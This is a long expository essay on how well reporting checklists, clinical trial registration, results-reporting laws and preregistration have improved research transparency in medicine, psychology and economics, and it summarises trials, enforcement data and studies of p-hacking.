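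Of the 324 manuscripts, the researchers could analyse 197. Most of the others were excluded because they did not report randomised trials, although the journals had been told to send only manuscripts that did. About a fifth of the authors in the analysis also chose the wrong extension or missed one that applied. The revised papers in the WebCONSORT group reported 51% of the items assessed, compared with 47% in the other group, a difference of 4 percentage points with an interval from −2 to 10. The researchers had hoped for 15 points, and the interval rules that out. They suggest that the combined list may have been too long, that it didn't explain how to satisfy each item, and that the revision stage may be too late.

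Two other teams tried to help authors earlier, while they were still writing. *Impact of an online writing aid tool* (Barnes, Boutron and colleagues, 2015) tested COBWEB, a tool that gives writers text boxes with prompts for each CONSORT item. Students wrote six sections of a trial report from a published protocol, and the trial found that the tool made their reports more complete. But the students were in an organised writing session, and authors outside such a session can ignore the prompts. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, sent authors similar prompts in a Word template. They randomised 130 authors but received only 37 finished manuscripts. Authors with the template reported 57% of items completely, compared with 50% for those who received only a recommendation of which guideline to use.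 The interval for the difference, from −5 to 18 percentage points, includes both no benefit and a fairly large one. Writing tools may still work, since the only trial under realistic conditions was too small to tell.

### Asking someone else to check

The option that takes journals the least effort is to ask peer reviewers, who already read manuscripts critically, to check the items. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two randomised trials of this, one with reports of trials and one with protocols (the plans that researchers write before a trial starts). Reviewers in the test groups received an extra email listing the ten most important items that authors often report badly. Among 243 published trial reports, those whose reviewers got the email adequately reported 69% of the ten items, compared with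 67% for the rest. Among 178 protocols, the figure was about 46% in both groups. The intervals exclude improvements of more than about 8 percentage points for trial reports and 6 for protocols. The researchers suspect that unpaid reviewers are already too busy, and note that reviewers often know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do.

Junior researchers with training and a narrower task can do better, at least at spotting what is missing. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 people who had never reviewed a trial report. After an online training module, each checked one manuscript with COBPeer, a tool that divides eight important CONSORT topics into specific questions, and compared the manuscript's main outcome with the one in the trial's public registration. Pairs of experienced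 reviewers of medical evidence judged the same manuscripts independently, and the team treated their verdict as correct.

On average, the juniors were right on 6.4 of the nine topics and the journals' usual reviewers on 5.0, even though each paper had only one junior and an average of 2.5 usual reviewers. On the CONSORT topics, the juniors caught 86% of the incomplete passages and the usual reviewers caught 20%. But the juniors also wrongly criticised 39% of the adequate passages, compared with 23% for the usual reviewers. They were particularly bad at judging how authors reported harms, where they objected to nearly every paper.

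Across all nine topics, 59% of the juniors' 593 complaints were justified, compared with 38% of the usual reviewers' 211. Since 39% of all the passages were inadequate, the usual reviewers' complaints were no more accurate than picking passages at random. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because nobody had asked them to check these topics and they had the rest of the paper to consider. A more important limit is that the study measured only how accurately people detected problems. It did not randomly assign manuscripts to one kind of review or test whether authors fixed anything as a result.

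*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a small randomised trial at *BMJ Open* that tested whether an editorial check makes papers more complete. A PhD student who knew the CONSORT reporting guideline well used the submitting authors' completed checklists to find the passages on eight important items. The student then wrote precise requests for whatever was missing, and the editor sent these to the authors with the ordinary reviews. For example, if a paper said only that the trial was "double-blind", the authors had to specify who did not know which treatment each participant received.

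Of the 24 manuscripts, 12 received the extra check. After revision, these adequately reported 1.43 more of the eight items than the other 12 (interval 0.31 to 2.58), adjusting for how complete the manuscripts were at the start. This estimate relies on an assumption about six manuscripts that authors never revised because the journal rejected them. Among the 18 revised manuscripts, the difference was 1.75 items. Six of the nine revised manuscripts in the checked group reached the maximum score, while only three of the nine in the other group improved at all.

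This is the most promising result of these experiments, but it comes from one checker at one journal. An earlier trial, in which a statistician gave papers an extra review against reporting guidelines, gives it some support. Speich and colleagues describe that trial's effect as strong, but Blanco and colleagues, whose team included the researcher who led the trial, call it slight and smaller than expected. Expert checking probably helps, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

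### Do checklists just produce box-ticking?

These studies largely support the common objection that authors will fill in a checklist without improving the paper, when nobody reads the checklist. In the ARRIVE trial, 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group had a completed checklist, and Hair and colleagues found much the same results when they looked at those papers alone. All 24 manuscripts in the *BMJ Open* trial had a completed CONSORT checklist, but before review they adequately reported fewer than five of the eight items on average.

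In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and Cobo (2018) compared checklists directly with papers. They picked 12 trials at random from three journals that require a checklist and publish it. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, and none used one. Of the other six, only one had a paper that matched its checklist on all six items examined. The sample is small, but the journals had published these checklists next to the papers, where any reader could have noticed the mismatch.

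Those researchers may have completed the checklist in good faith. One team ticked the item on allocation concealment, explaining that it made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one "blindly" for each participant. The team probably thought this answered the question, but a reader still can't tell whether anyone could have known the next assignment in advance, or put a card back and drawn another. The wording of the checklist could also mislead people. The 2010 item on blinding began with "If done", so a team reporting an unblinded trial might reasonably have skipped it. Blanco, Biggane and Cobo recommended deleting the phrase, and the 2025 version omits it. That version also comes with an expanded checklist that breaks each item into specific points, much as COBWEB and COBPeer did.

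So the objection is a poor argument for dropping checklists, though it is a good reason not to just file them away. In the *BMJ Open* trial, the same forms that had done little for the papers became useful once someone used them to find the relevant passages. The main difficulty is time, since the student needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check only eight items. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter checklists, starting with the most important items, but CONSORT has grown longer. A journal could still require authors to complete the full list and pay someone to check only part of it. *Trials*, which publishes many protocols, already uses expert reviewers to check reporting.

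Checking also comes too late to change how the researchers ran the study. If they did not conceal the allocation, an editor can only get them to say so, though that lets readers discount the result. SPIRIT, a related checklist for protocols, applies while researchers can still change their plans, but the protocols that Speich and colleagues examined adequately reported fewer than half of its ten selected items.

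## How did registering clinical trials become the rule, and what did it leave undone?

A trial's registration can show whether researchers chose the main outcome before they saw the results, which even a complete paper does not show. It also shows that the trial exists, even if nobody publishes it. Registration was unusual in 2004 but routine by about 2007, spreading much faster than confidence intervals or checklists had. Getting researchers to keep to what they registered, and to publish results at all, has been much harder.

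### A registry that companies could ignore

The cancer researcher John Simes had already argued for an international registry in 1986, in his paper *Publication bias*. He combined the published trials that compared a single drug with several drugs for advanced ovarian cancer, and patients on several drugs appeared to live significantly longer. But when he combined the trials in an existing cancer registry, which listed both published and unpublished trials, he found no significant difference. More complete papers would not have corrected this, because the missing trials had no papers.

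Under a 1997 law, the United States created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and required companies to register trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The registry opened on 29 February 2000, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Number of Registered Studies Over Time* (2014). In mid-2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, checked whether sponsors were complying with the law. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, had registered 95% of the trials it was required to register, but the drug industry had registered only 66%, as *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* reports.

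In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil. The suit accused the company of publishing only one of its five trials in children and teenagers, and of hiding evidence that the drug did not help them and might increase suicidal thinking. GlaxoSmithKline denied this, but settled in August for $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trial results online. Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases* recounts how other researchers later used the company's results database to show that its diabetes drug Avandia increased the risk of heart attack.

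### Eleven journals and a deadline

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, would not consider unregistered trials for publication. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required any trial that started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 to be registered by the time the first patient joined. Older trials had until 13 September 2005. The registry had to be free to the public, searchable, open to anyone registering a trial, and run by a non-profit organisation. The editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

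Even ClinicalTrials.gov needed changes. *ClinicalTrials.gov Scope Expanded* (Ripple, Tse and Zarin, 2005) explains that until October 2004 the registry accepted only trials that US agencies funded or that companies ran under an FDA application to test a new drug. Its staff then opened it to any trial that had ethical approval and followed its country's health regulations, and added fields for the details the editors wanted.

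Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted the entries before and after the deadline. The total rose 73% in less than five months, from 13,153 to 22,714, with a spike in the weeks around 13 September. The figures below leave out observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment.

| Who registered the trials | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
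|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |

The journals' rule is by far the best explanation for this. The 1997 law applied only to trials under an FDA new-drug application. In May, 4% of the companies' registered trials fell outside that category, compared with 45% of those they added by October. Of the trials that universities and similar bodies registered over the summer, 52% took place outside the United States. Drug industry associations had been encouraging companies to register since January 2005, which may explain part of the second row of the table but hardly explains the third.

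Drug scandals also helped registration spread. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Zarin says the public did not understand the importance of registries until the outcry over Paxil and the painkiller Vioxx. But she says the "avalanche" of registrations came only after the editors' announcement.

By April 2007 the registry held more than 40,000 trials. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical trial registration*, reviewed the policy for the committee and wrote that registration had been the exception three years earlier and "now it is the rule". They also extended the policy to early safety trials from July 2008. But nobody knew how many trials there were in total, so the share that had been registered was unknown.

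### Why the rule worked

Medical editors had been asking for confidence intervals since the 1980s with much less success, so their authority alone can't explain why registration became the rule. One difference is that they made registration a condition of publication, whereas they had only recommended confidence intervals. Another is that the most desirable journals imposed the rule on the same day, so an author could not avoid it by submitting to an equally prestigious rival. Researchers, especially at universities, need publications in such journals for their careers. Ganguli, in *A Question of Quality*, describes publication as a powerful incentive to fill out paperwork and notes that universities had the most dramatic surge in registrations before the deadline.

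The timing of registration let the editors influence trials that their journals never published. Researchers had to register before the first patient joined, years before they knew the results or which journal would accept the paper. Anyone who hoped to publish in the *Lancet* therefore had to register, although most of them would end up publishing elsewhere. A journal's rule about confidence intervals doesn't influence other journals' papers in this way, because an author can add the intervals after choosing a journal.

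The rule was also easy to follow and to check. The registry was free to use, and an editor could look for a registration number far more quickly than check a paper against CONSORT. From 2005 the National Library of Medicine, which runs ClinicalTrials.gov, copied the number into its index of medical articles when the paper gave one, so a reader could go straight from a paper to its registration.

### What a registration number leaves out

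A quick check can show that an entry exists, but not that it is informative. In May 2005, 91% of the entries for Merck's drug trials gave a term such as "investigational drug" instead of the treatment's name. By October Merck had corrected nearly all of them, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's entries and 11% of Pfizer's were still uninformative. Of the other companies registering trials, only Lilly had used such terms, in three entries.

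Entries were worse for the main outcome, which matters more for selective reporting. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left this field blank in 24% of the trials they registered that summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. The registry did not require the field, and some companies regarded their outcomes as trade secrets. Of the 657 entries that gave a main outcome and came from the ten largest drug companies, only 31% stated both a specific measure and when the researchers would take it, for example deaths from any cause at 30 days. Others gave only a general topic, such as "glucose regulation". A company with such an entry could test several measures of blood sugar at several times, publish the best result and still match its registration.

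The editors had foreseen this. In May 2005 they published a second statement, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues' *Update on Trials Registration*, which defined full registration and warned that they would treat entries with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. Huić, Marušić and Marušić's *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* (2011) tested whether the committee's own journals had kept to this standard, using 152 randomised trials those journals published between September 2005 and April 2008.

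Of these 152 trials, 118 had started recruiting before they registered. Most of those were older trials that the editors had allowed to register late. But 51 of the 152 had not registered before the September deadline. Since at most 34 of the 152 registered before recruiting, at least 17 of the 51 seem to have broken the rule, unless some of them registered on the last day.

Initially, 59 of the 152 trials had an empty main outcome field, but 48 of these gave the outcome elsewhere in the entry. The published main outcome differed from the registered one in 59 trials, though in 46 of those only because the field was empty. The authors had clearly added, dropped or demoted a main outcome in only about nine trials. Secondary outcomes changed more often, with at least 40 papers introducing new ones or leaving out registered ones.

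Oddly, 77% of the trials that registered on time had incomplete entries, compared with 48% of those that registered after recruitment began. Huić and colleagues suggest that researchers who are close to publishing have more reason to fill in the form properly. That is plausible, but then a complete entry can be a bad sign, since a team that registers near the end of a trial may be able to describe its outcomes precisely because it already knows the results.

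Huić and colleagues could not find out whether editors at the large journals checked trial registrations. Two of them worked on the *Croatian Medical Journal*, a member of the committee, and they admit that it had not checked whether the registrations of its five trials were adequate. They also found eight registry entries that someone had changed after the corresponding trial papers came out. They could see the changes only because the registry keeps old versions.

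For the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise with its registry entry. On average, a paper correctly reported 76% of its planned main outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new. The team found something to correct in 58 papers and wrote to the journal about each one.

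The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, often months later. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published none, and the *New England Journal* told the team that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* did publish letters but defended the undeclared changes in their papers, arguing that outcomes chosen in advance sometimes turn out to be poor ones. This is true, and COMPare's standard was strict, since a single undeclared minor outcome was enough to prompt a letter. But under CONSORT, which all five journals endorsed, authors may change their outcomes only if they declare and explain the change.

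Ten years after the 2005 deadline, journals still enforced registration mainly by checking that a paper had a registration number. But the registry let outsiders catch outcome switching. Before 2005, a project like COMPare would have had very little to compare the papers with.

### Heart trials before and after

If registration stops researchers from choosing a flattering outcome, fewer trials should report success. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this fall of 49 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly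 28 to 69).

Registration is a plausible explanation, since all the later trials were registered in advance and none of the earlier ones were. It may have worked by keeping researchers from switching their main outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome, and without a registered plan, researchers could have presented that benefit as the main result.

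But the registered and unregistered trials come from different years, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the figures equally well. Patients in later trials already received better care, including statins, so a new treatment had less room to help. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin considered some rival explanations, such as a change in how often companies co-sponsored the trials, and found little support for them. They could not test most of the others because they had no unregistered trials from the same years for comparison. It is reasonable to think that registration contributed, but we can't tell from the study how much.

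### The harder duty

The results of a registered trial can still go unpublished. Readers can then see from the registry that the trial took place, but doctors don't learn whether the treatment worked. Journals are badly placed to fix this, because the threat of rejection doesn't put pressure on researchers who don't want to publish.

In 2007 Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which made reporting trial results a legal duty. The law applies to most trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and medical devices, if the trial has some connection to the United States. It exempts the earliest safety trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Researchers must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the "primary completion date", when they collect the last measurement of the main outcome.

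The law left important details to later regulations, which took almost a decade. The final rule was issued in September 2016 and took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. It extended the duty to report results to products that the FDA had never approved, which matters because companies often abandon a product after a disappointing trial. According to Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), the obligation now covers positive and negative outcomes, whether or not the product reaches the market.

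Journals could have discouraged researchers from posting summaries in trial registries, since they usually refuse work already published elsewhere. Laine and colleagues had partly addressed this in 2007 by promising that the committee's journals would not count a registry summary of under 500 words as prior publication.

*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them, and on time or late for 64%. Companies did better than universities, and sponsors with many trials did much better than those with few.

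A more recent internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the law. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026), by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for the publication of trial results, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures differ partly because the law is so badly drafted that the FDA has to study a trial's files to decide whether the law applies. Both are lower than the 36% missing in 2019, but some of the improvement may just come from late reporting of old trials, since a result posted four years late still counts.

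Results are still often posted late. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reports that for drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, the average time to posting exceeded a year. Some of these delays were legal, because a company applying for approval can ask for more time. Trials that the FDA had asked for seem to fare somewhat better. RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research on studies that companies agreed to run after approval. It found that 88.2% of the completed trials had published results and 76.3% had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, though safety trials did worse.

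### A fine that nobody has paid

The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen to $15,107, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). At that rate, a sponsor whose results were a year overdue could owe about $5.5 million, but the FDA has never imposed such a fine.

Before it can, the agency sends a "pre-notice" asking for the results, then a formal notice that gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 pre-notices and eight formal notices from 2013 to April 2026. In October 2026 the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*). The formal notices do seem to get a reaction. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on notices and penalties lists a response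 letter for each of the six it sent between 2021 and 2024, though these came three and a half to ten months later.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to start imposing fines. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused the petition's other requests, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results. TranspariMED, which had suggested the approach, thinks most of the institutions had not heard from the FDA before about their duty to report results. The group expects the reminders to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar ones from European regulators worked well. Christopher Morten, a law professor who led the petition, worried that the effort might be "more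 symbolic than substantive", and the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch wanted fines.

Which of them is right depends largely on why the results are missing. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of far too often suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, more often see missed deadlines, staff who have left, and sponsors that no longer exist. Other lawyers said in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that many researchers do not know they have a duty to report results, or think of the journal article and forget the registry.

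The 2020 figures mostly support the innocent explanation, though lawyers who advise sponsors have an obvious reason to prefer it. If concealment were the main cause, large companies would probably have the worst record, since they have the most money at stake, but they had one of the best. Large companies employ people to handle this paperwork, while a university doctor who runs one trial may have no such help. Reminders should therefore recover many of the missing results. They will do little about a company that is hiding a harmful result, and for that case the FDA would need to show that it is willing to impose a fine.

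### Funders

Funders can act earlier than a regulator, because researchers want their money before and during the trial. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) holds back part of a grant until the researchers submit their final report. It also publishes the reports from its largest programme of trials and reviews in its own journal, whatever the results. *Publication rate for funded studies from a major UK health research funder* (2013) estimated that about 98% of that programme's projects since 2002 had published their reports. The withheld money probably helped, but so did a journal that would not reject dull results, and the study can't separate their effects.

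NIH has had similar powers for years. US law allows federal funders to withhold grant money when results are missing, and since 2017 NIH's own policy has required results from every trial it funds, including early ones that the law exempts. It rarely used these powers. In 2022 the government's inspector general for health examined 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 and 2020. Researchers had posted results on time for 35 trials, late for 12 and not at all for 25, and NIH kept giving new grants to some of those who had posted nothing. NIH ran the registry and had clearly led industry in 2004, but it did little better than the average sponsor at reporting results.

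Wellcome, a large British charity, relies more on the prospect of future grants to encourage reporting. In 2017 it joined other funders in a World Health Organization statement, promising to require summary results within a year and to consider applicants' past reporting when they apply for more funding. This costs little if someone keeps track of who has reported. But it gives no incentive to researchers who don't intend to apply again, whereas the NIHR's final payment matters to anyone who has already spent the money.

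## Why has preregistration spread more slowly in psychology and economics?

Medical editors made trial registration routine within about three years of announcing a rule that required it. In psychology, preregistration was almost unknown in 2013, and in 2022 only about 7% of articles had a preregistration that readers could open. Its supporters there relied mostly on free tools, small rewards and persuasion. Economics got a journal rule in 2018, but it covered only field experiments and let researchers register after the experiment had ended.

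### What worried psychologists

In 2011 the psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published an experiment in which listening to a Beatles song apparently made students about a year and a half younger. They got this result by making choices that many colleagues considered normal, such as which variables to report and when to stop collecting data. Each choice adds another way to get a significant result by chance. If an effect doesn't exist, testing for it halfway through the study and again at the end raises the chance of a significant result from 5% to about 8%. In their simulations, combining four kinds of choices raised it to about 61%.

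Trying different analyses until one gives a significant result became known as p-hacking. A related practice is to form a hypothesis after seeing the results, then write the paper as if the hypothesis had come first. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies and got significant results in 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes preregistration as one of the most widely endorsed reforms that followed.

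Psychologists could post their plans on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a free site run by the Center for Open Science, though Data Colada reports that OSF will stop accepting research files. The researchers who ran the 2011 experiment set up AsPredicted, which asks for less information. The Center for Open Science paid $1,000 prizes to researchers who published preregistered studies, and in 2014 *Psychological Science* began to print badges on articles with a preregistration or open data. Some journals also started to offer Registered Reports. Psychologists who did none of this could still publish in almost any journal.

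### Economics opens a registry

The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised trials in 2013. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) report in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* that the registry requires only basic information. Researchers can attach a pre-analysis plan, but only about half do, and nobody vets the plans. An economist may therefore call a trial preregistered when its entry contains little about how the team will analyse the data. Psychologists normally expect a preregistration to include those details.

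From January 2018 the association's journals required researchers to register field experiments, but accepted registration at any stage. Brodeur and colleagues counted a trial as preregistered only if its authors registered it before it ended. Only 35% of the results they collected from the association's journals from 2018 to 2021 came from such trials. *Research Registries* uses a simple economic model to argue that closing the registry to completed trials could lead more researchers to register, presumably because they could no longer wait until a journal required it.

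Preregistration still grew quickly in experimental economics. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports that 19 leading journals published seven papers with a preregistered experiment in 2017 and about 180 to 190 in 2023. Among the trials that Brodeur and colleagues examined, the preregistered share rose from under 15% in 2018 to 40% in 2021.

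The 2018 rule can't be the whole explanation. About 63% of trials were preregistered in both the *American Economic Review*, the association's main journal, and the *Journal of Political Economy*, which had no rule. In *Econometrica*, less than 5% were. These percentages are rough because some of the journals publish few trials. Authors who hoped to publish in the most prestigious journals may have registered just in case.

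In March 2025 most economics journals still had no policy on preregistration. Imai and colleagues checked 16 journals outside the association's own and found that one required preregistration, four encouraged it and 11 did neither. From January 2026, the Econometric Society's journals, which include *Econometrica*, require authors to preregister laboratory and online experiments and surveys unless an editor exempts them in advance, according to Theoretical Economics' *Papers with data*.

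### How common is it in psychology?

Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Transparent Research Practices in Psychology*, randomly sampled 200 of the empirical articles published in psychology journals in 2022. They found a preregistration they could open for 7% (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12). In a second sample of 200, from the 50 journals with the highest impact factors, they found one for 14% (8.5 to 19). In an earlier sample from 2014 to 2017, the rate was 2% (1 to 4).

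Even the 7% slightly overstates what psychology's own reform achieved. Of the 14 preregistrations in the first sample, six were on ClinicalTrials.gov or other registries built for medical research, and were probably due more to the medical editors' rule than to psychologists' efforts. Only eight articles, or 4%, had a plan on OSF or AsPredicted.

Psychologists at universities in German-speaking countries linked to a preregistration in 5% of their empirical articles in 2020, and the share rose every year, to 12% in 2023. Preregistration has spread more slowly among clinical psychologists. *Has transparency improved in clinical psychology?* compared articles from 2012, 2018 and 2024 and found only a modest increase.

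Preregistration is much more common in journals that publish many experiments. *Preregistration Prevalence* (Simonsohn, 2023) found at least one preregistered study in 43% of all 2022 papers in four such journals. *A Methodological Metamorphosis* reports a share of 40% in six leading journals in 2024. These figures are consistent with the field-wide 7%, because about 70% of the articles in that sample were not experiments. Preregistration has become fairly common among experimenters who publish in leading journals, but much of the rest of psychology has hardly adopted it.

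Surveys of researchers give higher figures still, partly because they count people instead of papers. Of the 519 experimental economists who answered Imai and colleagues' survey in 2023, 86% had preregistered at least one study. A psychologist who has preregistered one of 20 papers counts as a "yes" in a survey, even though only 5% of that psychologist's papers were preregistered. One preregistered paper with four authors can also add four people to a survey's count. Surveys also include preregistered studies that won't appear in a journal for years.

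People who like preregistration are more likely to answer questions about it. Imai and colleagues recruited through an association's mailing list shortly before a panel on the subject at its conference, and they warn that their respondents may be unusually favourable. Spitzer and Mueller, in *Preregistration on the rise?*, found some of their 289 participants by contacting people who had already written preregistrations. But this bias doesn't fully explain the economists' 86%, since 71% of those who had ever preregistered said they had done so for every study since their first.

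### Did badges help?

The evidence on badges is mostly about data sharing, and it is mixed. Kidwell and colleagues (2016) found that fewer than 3% of articles in *Psychological Science* reported open data before the journal introduced badges, compared with 39% in the first half of 2015. Comparison journals hardly changed. But the journal introduced its other statistical reforms, including the new advice on confidence intervals, at the same time as badges, and it may have attracted authors who already wanted to share data.

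Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett (2020) randomly assigned 160 *BMJ Open* articles to two equal groups and offered a badge for data sharing in only one. Researchers shared data for two articles in each group. These numbers are too small to rule out some benefit from badges (the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.1 to 9), but sharing clearly remained rare even when a badge was offered. Badges may motivate researchers only where their colleagues already admire the practice being rewarded. The trial did not test whether badges lead to more preregistration.

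Badges don't guarantee that authors followed their plan, either. Hardwicke and colleagues cite a check of 27 articles that earned a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Of these, 25 departed from their plan, and 24 of those did not disclose every departure.

### Why so few psychologists do it

The main difference from medicine is that most psychologists lose nothing by not preregistering. They never faced anything like the medical editors' shared deadline, and an assessment of 90 psychology journals, which Hardwicke and colleagues cite, found that most had no explicit policy on a range of open practices.

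Psychologists also ask for more detail than the medical editors did. Researchers register a trial by filling in a form, while a good preregistration specifies how they will measure each variable, whom they will exclude and which analysis they will run. PreReg (2023), a German service that helps psychologists with these plans, reports that the main obstacles in Spitzer and Mueller's survey were the time preregistration takes and uncertainty about what to include. Many psychologists also work with existing data, so it is hard to verify that they wrote the plan before looking at the data.

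Economists' opinions of preregistration seem to have less effect on whether they use it than one would expect. In Imai and colleagues' survey, over 80% of the economists who were very unfavourable to preregistration had used it. Among all respondents, the most common reasons for preregistering were to signal credibility and to satisfy leading journals. The unfavourable economists may also have had co-authors who insisted on it. More than three-quarters of respondents wanted guidelines, but fewer than a quarter wanted their association to make preregistration mandatory.

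### Do the plans constrain anyone?

A vague plan leaves plenty of room for p-hacking. *A Cross-Sectional Study of the Completeness of Preregistrations by Psychological Authors* checked the plans behind articles published in 2020 for six basics, including the expected result, the sample size and the analysis. About half had all six, and plans for articles in more prestigious journals were no more complete. *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology* compared the plans and papers of 300 studies. The plans often lacked detail, and authors frequently departed from them without saying so, especially in data collection, the statistical model and the exclusion of participants. Longer templates tended to produce plans that another researcher could follow.

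If preregistration prevents p-hacking, preregistered studies should confirm their hypotheses less often. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by matching 193 preregistered psychology studies, all of which had earned a prize or a badge, with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. They did have larger samples, and their authors more often calculated in advance how many participants they needed.

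This result is disappointing for supporters of preregistration, though larger samples may have hidden part of the benefit. A larger study is more likely to detect a real effect, which raises the share of positive results even if p-hacking has gone down.

Parapsychology is a useful comparison because most scientists think it has no real effects to detect. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, compared studies on an early parapsychology registry with unregistered ones that journals published in the same period. Results were significant in 16% of the preregistered studies and 46.6% of the others. The gap could come partly from journals rejecting null results, since a registry lists studies whether or not they are published.

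The most detailed evidence comes from economics. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. They divided each estimate by its standard error, which gives a ratio above 1.96 when the result is significant at the 5% level. Without p-hacking or selective publication, the number of results should not jump suddenly at 1.96, so a pile of results just above it and a gap just below suggest that at least one of these occurred.

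Among results close to the significance threshold, those from preregistered trials were about 2 percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Within the preregistered trials, results close to the threshold were about 10 points less likely to be significant when the trial had a full pre-analysis plan than when it did not. The researchers also estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than non-significant ones.

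| Trials | Articles | How many times likelier a significant result was to reach print |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |
| Preregistered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |

These results suggest that registration alone achieves little and that writing a plan helps, but the evidence for plans is uncertain. If only the plan mattered, preregistered trials without one should look about the same as unregistered trials, yet they look worse. Perhaps economists who register only to satisfy a journal are more inclined to p-hack, and those who write a plan are more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit of a plan might disappear if journals required everyone to write one. In the test based on the 1.96 threshold, trials with a plan did not differ clearly from unregistered ones. The comparison of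 plans was also not part of the study's own preregistration, because Brodeur and colleagues added it after seminar participants suggested it.

Their closer reading of the registrations shows that researchers still had considerable freedom to choose which outcomes to report. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight articles reported no registered outcome. Only 29 of the 83 trials had been registered before they started.

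Economists often fail to report what they planned, too. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, traced more than 5,000 hypotheses from 318 preregistered trials. Eight to nine years later, only 42% of the hypotheses had public results. About 64% of those results were not significant, so economists were willing to report some null results, at least in working papers or appendices.

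The team then ran an experiment on the trials' authors. Emailing them a blank form for the missing results had no effect on how many they reported. When the team sent a form already filled in with whatever results it had found, authors supplied 10% of the missing ones and explained why a further 16% were missing, for example because the data collection never took place. Adding an offer of paid research assistance made no difference. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues conclude that fairly inexpensive, personal contact works better than a general appeal. This gives some reason to doubt the effectiveness of the FDA's mass reminders about missing trial results, although companies that receive those also have a legal duty to report them.

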